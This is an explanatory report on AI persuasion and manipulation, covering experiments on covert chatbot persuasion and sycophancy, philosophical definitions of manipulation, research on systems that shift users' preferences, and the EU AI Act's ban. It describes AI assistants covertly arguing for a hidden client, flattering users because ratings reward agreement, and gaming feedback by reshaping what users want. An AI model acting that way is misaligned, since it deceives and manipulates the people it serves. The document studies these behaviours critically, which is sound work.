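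Ordinary training can matter more than any of this. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, though they were thought to be the same size and OpenAI had not released either as a persuasion tool. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. In conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the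 group of human persuaders.

The advantage came largely from the amount of information provided. When the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

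Much of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the opinion change GPT-4o caused remained after one month. When 2,782 people in the 2026 study were surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. A conversation a few days before a referendum would therefore matter far more than one several months earlier.

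These experiments paid people to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot platform with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from three US states. New users could import a summary of their preferences written by the assistant they already used. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 users into groups.

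Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, but one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which the chatbot openly argued against the user's position.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the covert arguments would have shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

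The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did come up, the sentences that named it had a median total of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Adjusting for the people whom the arguments never reached doubles the covert effect to 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. Timing probably explains another part, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations gave an opening for the topic within a day of that survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14. That figure is less reliable because these people had chosen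 to talk about different things from the others.

Anna's case falls between the two conditions. The operator in variant B conceals its purpose, as in the covert condition, but it doesn't need to wait for a chance to bring up the referendum, because Anna asks about it herself. Velez and colleagues note that a chatbot has the most opportunity to persuade when the user asks about the issue. But they chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent campaign.

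### Narrowing the arguments a person meets

Once people reveal which way they lean, typical assistants already give them more arguments for that side than against it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations, the ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. Overall, it gave 63% more supporting than opposing arguments. With a version instructed to be sycophantic, the 29-point gap grew to 59. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

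Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in personal disputes, where sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This may be one reason people who read them were less inclined to apologise.

A slant can also develop during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people in the United States to consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a fixed statement against their own view. The others debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which began on the opposite side. In some debates, the model also had the participant's demographic details, short self-description and written opinion.

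Participants' opinions barely changed, and neither chatbot changed them significantly more than the fixed statement did. The chatbots' stated positions shifted much more, by 1.19 points on a five-point scale for the standard chatbot and 1.48 for the personalised one, a difference small enough to be chance. The average gap between participant and standard chatbot shrank from 3.46 to 1.71 points, mostly because the chatbot's position moved towards the participant's. The study had about 80 people per group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on human opinion.

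Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much. They also rated the personalised chatbot as no more sycophantic than the standard one. Someone who starts a debate to hear the other side may therefore hear less of it than they realise. Personal stories were among the most effective ways to make the model yield, which fits Kelley and Riedl's result from debates between models.

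These measurements all describe what the models wrote. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to testing how a one-sided selection affects readers. In the third week on their platform, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable account and others a balanced one. Among 2,922 people, those who got the favourable account ended up 0.168 standard deviations more positive about social media than the others. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.101.

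This is about five times the effect of the covert remarks on basic income and half the effect of the open conversation. It may be the best available guide to what a slanted answer does when the user is already discussing the topic. But the researchers assigned the slant at random, regardless of what each person already thought. In variant A, the missing arguments are the ones Anna would have liked least, and she may be less likely to notice that they are missing.

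### Changing what a person does

Changes in opinion are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and actions could be unrelated, and in which conversations full of information, which are good at changing opinions, were less effective at producing political action. They therefore tested donations separately.

Researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. In an experiment involving 2,888 people, the canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity, in text conversations lasting about ten minutes. People who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than those who had chatted about something else, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.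 When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

The money was real, but it was a small windfall participants had just received. Voting takes more effort, and none of the experiments described here recorded a vote.

Sycophancy can also affect how people treat each other. Cheng and colleagues examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in a dispute. After a sycophantic reply, 50% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% after a disapproving one. This analysis was exploratory and again had no neutral comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The researchers found that contact with other people came to seem less rewarding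 over time.

Some evidence suggests that tuning also changes how people use the assistant itself. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some models drew on earlier conversations, some on a survey participants had filled in beforehand, and some on neither. People with personalised models came to differ from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the approving model with similar questions.

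In Velez and colleagues' main experiment, people whose chatbot covertly argued against their views rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. They still sent about as many messages as the control group over the eight weeks.

### Why personalisation can raise trust but add little persuasion

Eder and colleagues measured trust and opinion change in the same people. Participants found a model that shared their opinion more trustworthy, competent and warm. They also rated it more persuasive, although it changed their opinions less than a model that disagreed. Matching the model's personality to the user's had little benefit, and introverts trusted an introverted model less than extroverts did. Cheng and colleagues likewise found 6–9% higher trust in the approving model.

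This is compatible with the 0.43 points that personalisation added in the 2025 persuasion experiments, because users can trust an assistant without changing their opinions about other things. A person who hears a good case for what they already believe may find it convincing and have no reason to change position.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, the model's position was fixed, so personal information could only affect how it argued. Tailoring the arguments made little difference, apparently because most people respond to much the same facts. In a consumer product, personal information can also change the position itself, so that one user reads a case for the rent cap and another a case against it. The 0.43 points are therefore relevant to variant B. They suggest that the client would gain more from a model that supplies many facts than from Anna's profile, although the client could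 still use the profile to tell whether she needed persuading at all. The figure is almost no help in judging variant A, where the assistant adapts its position to Anna.

Some earlier research suggests that personalisation has a larger effect. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4, given basic facts about its debating partner, was 81.7% more likely than a human opponent to increase the partner's agreement. That figure combines the advantages of using an AI and of knowing the person. The 2025 persuasion study compared AI with AI and was far larger, so its estimate deserves more weight.

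Trust could still increase influence indirectly, because people who trust an assistant may consult it more often and on more subjects. Covert persuasion mostly failed because conversations offered too few openings for it, so more frequent use could increase influence more than better arguments would. The evidence for this indirect effect is weak so far. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the platform beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but the difference could be due to chance. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings encountered more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose conversations had offered few, but they were no more persuaded.

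People also seem to want agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less keen to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic model, but the alternative condemned them. A company that wants users to return may therefore have good reason to avoid a disapproving assistant but little reason to make a typical one more flattering.

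### Years of use, whole electorates and assistants people choose

The longest of these experiments exposed people to a persuasive assistant for eight weeks, and the follow-ups after five to ten months were with people who had taken part in short conversations. Neither design can show what years of daily use would do. Repeated conversations might renew an effect before it faded, or people might learn to discount what the assistant tells them. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did, which suggests that experience may offer some protection. But frequent users also differ from others in ways the experiment did not control for.

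Effects on a whole electorate are even harder to estimate. A 1-point shift could decide a close referendum if it moved everyone in the same direction, as variant B might. In variant A, assistants would push supporters and opponents of the rent cap in opposite directions, so the two sides might move apart while the average stayed the same. A study that reported only the average would not show this. People also discuss politics with friends and family, who may pass on an assistant's arguments or supply the ones it left out. Experiments that treat each participant separately cannot measure these effects.

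Conversations about elections are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, which found that about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. This is an average, and some people raise politics often while others never do. Those who raise it often are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

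Nearly all the participants used a system that researchers had chosen for them, usually for less than half an hour and for pay. People who pick an assistant themselves, give it their history and come to rely on it may trust it more, and they may pick one that suits their existing views. Random assignment removes the effect of such choices, which helps identify causes but leaves out part of what happens in ordinary life.

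Velez and colleagues came closest to studying ordinary use, but their participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, and the chatbot followed an instruction the researchers wrote. To test variant A, researchers would have to let an assistant adapt to each person's ratings over many months and compare its users with people whose assistant did not adapt.

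## When influence counts as manipulation

Whether a system manipulated people depends on how it changed their opinions. Persuasion experiments measure the size of the change, which can be ten percentage points whether the cause is a good argument, a lie or a threat.

### Five kinds of influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguish between kinds of influence in much the same way.

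| Kind of influence | How it works | Example from the rent referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Openly offers facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject | An assistant says it will argue for the cap, then cites evidence |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear without removing any or changing financial incentives | An assistant always puts the case for the cap first |
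| Deception | Deliberately causes a belief that the deceiver thinks is false | An assistant invents a study of rent caps |
| Coercion | Leaves the person only one acceptable option | A landlord threatens to evict tenants who vote for the cap |
| Manipulation | Works by bypassing or impairing the person's ability to decide | An assistant plays on Anna's fear of eviction so that she stops weighing the costs |

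The categories overlap. Both teams treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and it doesn't require a false statement. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can describe real recent crashes. Coercion leaves the victim's reasoning intact. A tenant who votes as the landlord demands has made a sensible choice from bad options. Nudges are the hardest to classify. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate is giving accurate information, but may also be exploiting a quirk in how people respond to numbers.

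Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, including manipulation. The word has the same broad meaning in the opinion experiments, so a large persuasive effect is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most proposals into three groups. One group defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. This definition fits subliminal messages, but Anna thinks about what her assistant writes, so on a strict reading a chatbot would hardly ever manipulate anyone. A looser reading that covers every non-rational influence would count graphic warnings about smoking, and even dressing up for a job interview, as manipulation.

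Others define manipulation as trickery that gets a person to adopt a faulty belief, an inappropriate emotion or a distorted pattern of attention. This definition fits a slanted answer well, because Anna may give too much attention to one side even if every sentence is true. It does not fit nagging or peer pressure, which involve no trickery. A definition based on pressure covers those but misses misdirection. Some philosophers therefore accept either trickery or pressure, while Shlomo Cohen argues that no strict definition will work and that cases resemble the clear examples more or less closely.

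### Systems that nobody designed to manipulate

Carroll and colleagues ask how these ideas apply to software whose designers did not want to manipulate anyone. They describe manipulation by AI in terms of four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence the user when doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram that links the system's actions to its reward. If a path from actions to reward runs through the user's beliefs or preferences, the system has an incentive to affect those beliefs or preferences. In variant A, Anna's ratings reward agreement whether or not her opinion changes. A system that optimises over many conversations could also gain by making her more partisan, if that led her to rate one-sided answers even higher.

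A system with an incentive to manipulate people may still not do so, because training may never produce the behaviour that would be rewarded. A language model can also manipulate without such an incentive, because it can pick up manipulative habits from novels and websites in its training text.

Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues avoid claims about machine minds and ask whether the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. One definition they discuss counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and expected it to do at least as well as any of them. But checking this requires knowing the system's goals and its picture of the world, which are hard to read from the billions of numbers in a language model. Another approach is to change the consequences and see whether the behaviour adapts. If Anna began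 to reward counterarguments and the assistant then supplied them, her ratings were probably driving the omission. This test would distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident, but it would not prove that the assistant had planned anything.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Nagging fits neither category, because people notice and dislike it but can still refuse. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works (*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, 2022). It is also unclear what a person has to know for an influence not to be covert.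 Anna knows she is talking to an AI, but she probably doesn't know how her ratings have changed its answers.

Harm usually means that a person ends up worse off than they otherwise would have. This is hard to apply to politics, where people disagree about which outcomes are worse. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separate process harm from outcome harm. On their account, manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The EU's ban on manipulative AI, by contrast, depends on significant harm.

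Nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques and, separately, how many people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The model had a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one condition it was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another it was instructed not to deceive. How often it used the techniques did not consistently predict how many people changed their beliefs or behaviour. An auditor therefore can't judge how well manipulative techniques worked by counting them in transcripts, or conclude from little change in opinion that the model used none.

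Variant A involves an incentive, some covertness and arguably some harm, but intent is doubtful. Some philosophers respond to such cases by dropping the requirement of intent, some keep it and conclude that the software does not manipulate, and some say it manipulates only in a looser sense. Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning that a manipulator uses whatever influences people without caring whether it shows them good reasons. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* applies the idea to website design, which can serve a manipulative function even if no person or group intended the result.

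Training on approval closely fits this description, because a thumbs-up records that Anna liked an answer, not whether it gave her good reasons. One can also attribute the carelessness to the designer, who failed to guard against manipulative behaviour. This seems more useful for regulation because it identifies someone who could have acted differently. After OpenAI's public account of the GPT-4o update in 2025, a company can hardly say it could not have foreseen that training on ratings might produce flattery.

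### The verdict on Anna's assistant

Variant B is manipulation on almost any of these accounts, because the operator hides its client and uses Anna's profile to find what will work on her. Anna took the arguments as advice from an apparently neutral assistant, and would probably have been more sceptical had she known who was paying. This is a reply to someone who thinks manipulation must strictly bypass reason, and who might object that Anna considered true arguments and made up her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar test from Alan Strudler, which is whether the influence works only because the person is unaware of how it comes about. If Anna learned about the client and found the arguments just as convincing, the case for calling it manipulation would be weaker, although the operator would still have concealed something she had reason to know.

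In variant C, Anna asked for an advocate and got one, so this is persuasion by request. But her request does not cover invented evidence, and it counts for less if she typed the instruction two years ago and has forgotten it.

Whether Variant A is manipulation depends on what the company did. If it trained on ratings and never checked whether opposing arguments were disappearing, Klenk's view supports a charge of manipulation. If it tested for the problem, corrected what it found and missed this case, the omission looks more like an accident. Anna could therefore receive the same paragraph from two companies and have been manipulated by only one. People who require intent would say that neither company manipulated her, but they would still have to explain what the careless company did wrong.

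### When the system changes what it measures

An assistant that learns Anna's preferences may also change them, so they may not be the fixed standard we have treated them as so far. Ashton and Franklin point out that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether its model of them has improved, whether they have changed on their own, or whether it has shaped their behavior to suit its objective.

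Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who for health reasons tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing people's worries about health satisfies them more than urging them to eat well. It therefore soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly content. A satisfaction survey would record this as a success, even though Alice would have been horrified by it when she gave the instruction.

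To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues write θ for everything about a person that affects how they judge an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. The score R for an action a at time t then depends on which θ does the judging:

judged by current preferences: Σ R(aₜ; θₜ)

judged by initial preferences: Σ R(aₜ; θ₀)

The sums are the same if θ never changes. In another of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100 but makes him a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If doing nothing scores zero, a system that looks at least three steps ahead and scores each step by Bob's preferences at that time will therefore convert him.

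Shortening the system's horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but erodes trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will recommend it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

Gârbacea observes that users who are satisfied with a standard assistant can't tell how much better a personalised one might serve them, because they have nothing to compare it with. Users whose personalised assistant has changed what they want also lack a comparison. Gârbacea calls the worst form of this change "preference laundering", in which long use turns the system's own objectives into the user's preferences.

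### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement a system should serve. Each answer either permits influence that people may reasonably object to or forbids so much that the system can barely act.

| The system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Changing the user into someone easier to please can pay |
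| The user at the end | Any influence passes if the user comes to approve of it |
| The user at the start | The system can lock in early views and resist a later change of mind |
| The user as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path |
| The user at each moment, with preferences developing exactly as they would without the system | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
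| The user at each moment, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of the user that could result, all of whom must prefer the system to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The preferences a person held before using the system are an appealing baseline because the system did not create them, but serving them may harm the person. A therapy chatbot that does so may encourage the unhealthy thinking a patient arrived with, or even make the patient unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, though he will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him. Serving Anna's preferences from last January would similarly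 mean ignoring whatever she has since learned about rents.

Another option is to compare Anna with the person she would have become without the assistant. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method that predicts, before a recommender is released, how it would change its users. The method defines a set of safe shifts and penalises departures from them. In simulations, the penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts. It is difficult to decide what counts as safe. Ashton and Franklin object that the method treats as natural the change a user would undergo with random recommendations. It is no easier to say what Anna would have done without an assistant, since she might have read a newspaper, asked her brother or used another chatbot. This baseline also treats polarisation as normal if people would have become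 more polarised without the system.

Ashton and Franklin propose asking people about their **meta-preferences**, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and one of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A system that changed that taste would be helping its user, but a purely causal measure could not distinguish this help from manipulation. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could describe a likely change and ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content.

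Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could influence a person's meta-preferences and then change their ordinary preferences with apparent permission. A company that asks users about their meta-preferences may also dislike the answers. For example, a platform that earns money from attention has little reason to act on a user's wish to spend less time there.

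*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) emphasises the process by which preferences form. People have views about how their preferences should form, as well as what they should be. They generally accept learning and deliberate self-improvement, and reject subliminal influence and induced addiction. This approach has a considerable advantage in politics, because nobody has to decide which opinion on rent caps Anna should end up with. People only have to agree on which ways of forming an opinion are acceptable, though that is still difficult.

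In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to combine these ideas. They start from evidence that people construct preferences through experience and hold several layers of them at once: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and broad values. They propose that an assistant try to improve a person's wellbeing within five constraints. It should avoid setting the layers against one another, keep its influence within limits, and not increase factual errors that affect what the person wants. The person should be able to endorse the result on later reflection. When the assistant is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

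The limit on influence is the most concrete constraint. At each time t, it measures the distance between the preferences expected with the assistant and those expected under a baseline:

Δ(t) = distance(expected θₜ with the assistant, expected θₜ under the baseline)

Each Δ(t) must stay within one limit, and the sum of all Δ(t) must stay within another. These limits could flag Alice's assistant, which would pass a test of later endorsement because Alice approves by the end. But the formula compares averages, so a developer who applied it to all users together could miss the opposing shifts in variant A.

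Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the limits, and acknowledge that choosing them involves value judgements. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention fails when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Their paper includes no experiment, so it provides a framework for stating the problem but not yet a test that a regulator could run.

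### Can giving people what they prefer manipulate them?

Part of Gârbacea's case for personalisation is that it respects people's freedom to define their own values. A company could push that thought further and argue that an assistant which gives users what they prefer cannot manipulate them. The argument needs four premises:

1. Anna's ratings and instructions show what she prefers.
2. Those preferences are her own.
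3. By preferring an answer, she agrees to the way it influences her.
4. Influence that a person agrees to is not manipulation.

Ratings are imperfect evidence of what Anna prefers. She may give a thumbs-up because an answer pleases her in the moment, even though on reflection she would rather hear both sides. The company can reply that every other source of evidence is worse, because a developer who overrides her choices based on what it thinks she really wants is being paternalistic. This is a good reason to follow explicit instructions, so it supports variant C. It gives little support to variant A, where nobody asked Anna whether she wanted the opposing case left out.

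One objection is that Anna's preferences aren't her own if the assistant helped to produce them, as it may have done and as it did with Alice. A defender can answer that parents, friends and newspapers shape everybody's preferences, so if outside influence disqualified a preference, nobody would have any of their own. Gârbacea makes a related point, that a single model for everyone also influences people by imposing the majority's tastes. These replies show that an outside cause isn't enough to discredit a preference, but not that all causes are alike. An assistant that learns from Anna's approval can change the preferences she will later use to judge it, and she is less likely to notice this than to notice her newspaper's politics.

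The inference from preferring an answer to agreeing to its influence is even weaker. Anna can like a paragraph without knowing what the assistant omitted or why. In the company's defence, people constantly accept influence they don't fully understand, such as an editor's choice of stories or a doctor's choice of words, but they have some idea of what editors and doctors are for. Anna thinks her assistant is there to inform her, so her trust in it does not extend to a filter she has never heard of.

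Agreement seems to matter morally. Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who asks a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics, which is hard to call manipulation. One objection is that people sometimes agree because someone has manipulated them into agreeing. A defender can exclude such cases by counting only informed agreement that the person can withdraw. This supports the fourth premise but undermines the third, because liking an answer is not informed agreement. The argument therefore succeeds only for users who know roughly how the system will influence them and have chosen it, as in variant C but not variant A.

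### What a ban on shifting opinions would catch

Assistants need not avoid all influence on opinions. Some researchers treat all intentional influence on users as manipulation, which lets them avoid difficult judgements about harm. Carroll and colleagues (2023) reply that software that chooses the order of maths exercises is meant to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. The same is true of a news service that keeps its readers informed.

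Hackenburg and colleagues found that supplying facts makes models more persuasive, so a limit on the size of opinion change would heavily restrict informative answers, including accurate ones, while allowing vague answers that changed no one's opinion. It would also count against the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

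Calling people manipulated can be a way of dismissing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Sarah Skwire's suggestion that two economists called certain sales practices manipulative because they considered the resulting purchases irrational. The losing side in a referendum could likewise claim that the winning side's voters were manipulated because it considers their votes irrational. A regulator who inferred manipulation from how people voted would risk treating an unpopular opinion as evidence of tampering.

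A rule about process avoids much of this. It could prohibit hiding a paying client, inventing evidence or exploiting a recorded fear, however Anna votes. Omission is harder to regulate, because every teacher and journalist leaves things out and no answer can contain every argument. A rule could still prohibit the assistant from presenting a partial case as complete, and require it to give Anna the strongest opposing arguments if she asks.

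## The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the AI practices the EU prohibits. Two of these bans matter for an assistant like Anna's. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerable people. Both have applied since 2 February 2025. They bind providers, which put AI systems on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally.

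The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left both bans unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

To find a breach of Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish all of the following:

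1. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
3. The distortion appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

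The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The main guide to their meaning is *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which the European Commission approved as a draft in February 2025 and adopted that July as C(2025) 5052. In the February text, the Commission favours a narrow reading of the bans, because they carry the Act's highest fines and interfere most with other people's freedom. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

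### Which techniques count

Most of the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques involve sounds or images too faint or brief to notice, which a text chatbot doesn't use. But the Commission also lists misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people overlook other content. An assistant that gives Anna six arguments for the rent cap and none against it comes fairly close to that description.

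The European Commission reads "purposefully" broadly, to cover techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that objectively aim to do so. A system can learn such techniques without anyone intending to manipulate. One of the Commission's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which a system can "game" through manipulation. This is close to variant A, where Anna's own ratings made the assistant one-sided.

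However, the guidelines do not count a technique as purposeful if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps against likely significant harm. The legal answer for variant A could therefore depend on whether the company ever tested for disappearing counterarguments, much as the philosophical answer did under Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness.

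Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The Commission generally excludes ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce by accident, if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. This exclusion is less certain to apply when a company deploys the system in a context the Commission considers sensitive, such as elections. It is unclear whether a general-purpose assistant counts as deployed in that context whenever a user asks about a vote.

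The ban does not cover training as such. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act excludes research and development before a system goes on the market. This exclusion would not help the company in variant A, because its assistant adapts to Anna after release.

### Persuasion and personalised answers

Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), in its summary of the guidelines, describes such persuasion as presenting arguments or information in a way that may appeal to emotions as well as reason, while explaining what the system is for and how it works. An assistant may therefore argue passionately for a rent cap if Anna knows that it is an advocate. The same answer would be harder to defend as lawful persuasion if she took it for neutral advice.

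Personalisation alone does not make an answer manipulative. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission does not consider advertisements based on a user's preferences inherently manipulative. The same reasoning should apply to personalised recommendations, such as a film suggestion or a reading list on housing policy. But the Commission also gives "personalised manipulation" as an example of a prohibited technique, in which a system tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data and influences their choices to the point of significant harm. Both kinds of system use a profile, so a regulator has to look at what the system concealed and what harm followed.

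Similarly, the Act's preamble does not treat common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, as harmful manipulation in themselves if they comply with the law (European Commission, *Recital 29*).

### A distorted decision

The ban requires either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a company can break it without intending the distortion. It need not intend harm either. The European Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that is meant to encourage healthy habits but pushes some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if a user could foreseeably suffer a heart attack and the provider took no suitable precautions.

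The effect need not have happened yet if the system is capable of producing it. Capability is judged by scientific knowledge and by what is known of the system's influence in real life, so persuasion experiments could become evidence. In the study by Velez and colleagues, a single open conversation moved opinion far more than eight weeks of covert remarks, so a regulator would cite the conversation and a company would cite the remarks. Neither result shows that anyone's ability to decide was impaired, because accurate facts can also change people's minds.

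The Commission takes an appreciable impairment to mean a substantial reduction in someone's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. An informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on one's behaviour. Few chatbot users know much about these effects, so a literal reading would make most of their decisions uninformed. Requiring the reduction to be substantial prevents this.

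Regulators would normally ask how the technique affects an average member of the group it targets, an approach the Commission borrows from consumer law. This works badly when every user gets a different answer. The guidelines therefore allow a regulator to examine the effect on a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. This suits Anna's case well. The regulator could ask how the missing arguments affected her, given what she already knew and believed.

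It must also compare Anna's decision with the one she would otherwise have made. That decision can be a vote, because Article 5, unlike the EU's unfair-practices directive, is not limited to commercial choices. But the ballot is secret, and Anna may not know how she would have voted without the assistant. The comparison is still required, though the Commission makes it easier by asking only for a plausible causal link.

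### Significant harm

The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types. It judges whether harm is significant by its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale and intensity, by how vulnerable the affected people are, and by whether the harm lasts or can be reversed. Injuries can qualify as significant harm, but bruises usually don't. Small harms can build up, and the European Commission's page on Recital 29 also includes harms that accumulate over time. For example, a companion chatbot that gradually makes a user emotionally dependent could cause serious psychological harm even if no single message does.

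Harm to a group is a more difficult case. Suppose 1 million people use the operator's assistant before a referendum in which 4 million people vote, and its covert arguments switch 1% of the users to the client's side. That effect is about as large as the uncertain estimate from the covert experiment by Velez and colleagues. The 10,000 switched votes would reverse a result of 50.2% to 49.8%. A statistician might be able to show that the campaign changed the result, but nobody could identify the 10,000 people whose votes it changed.

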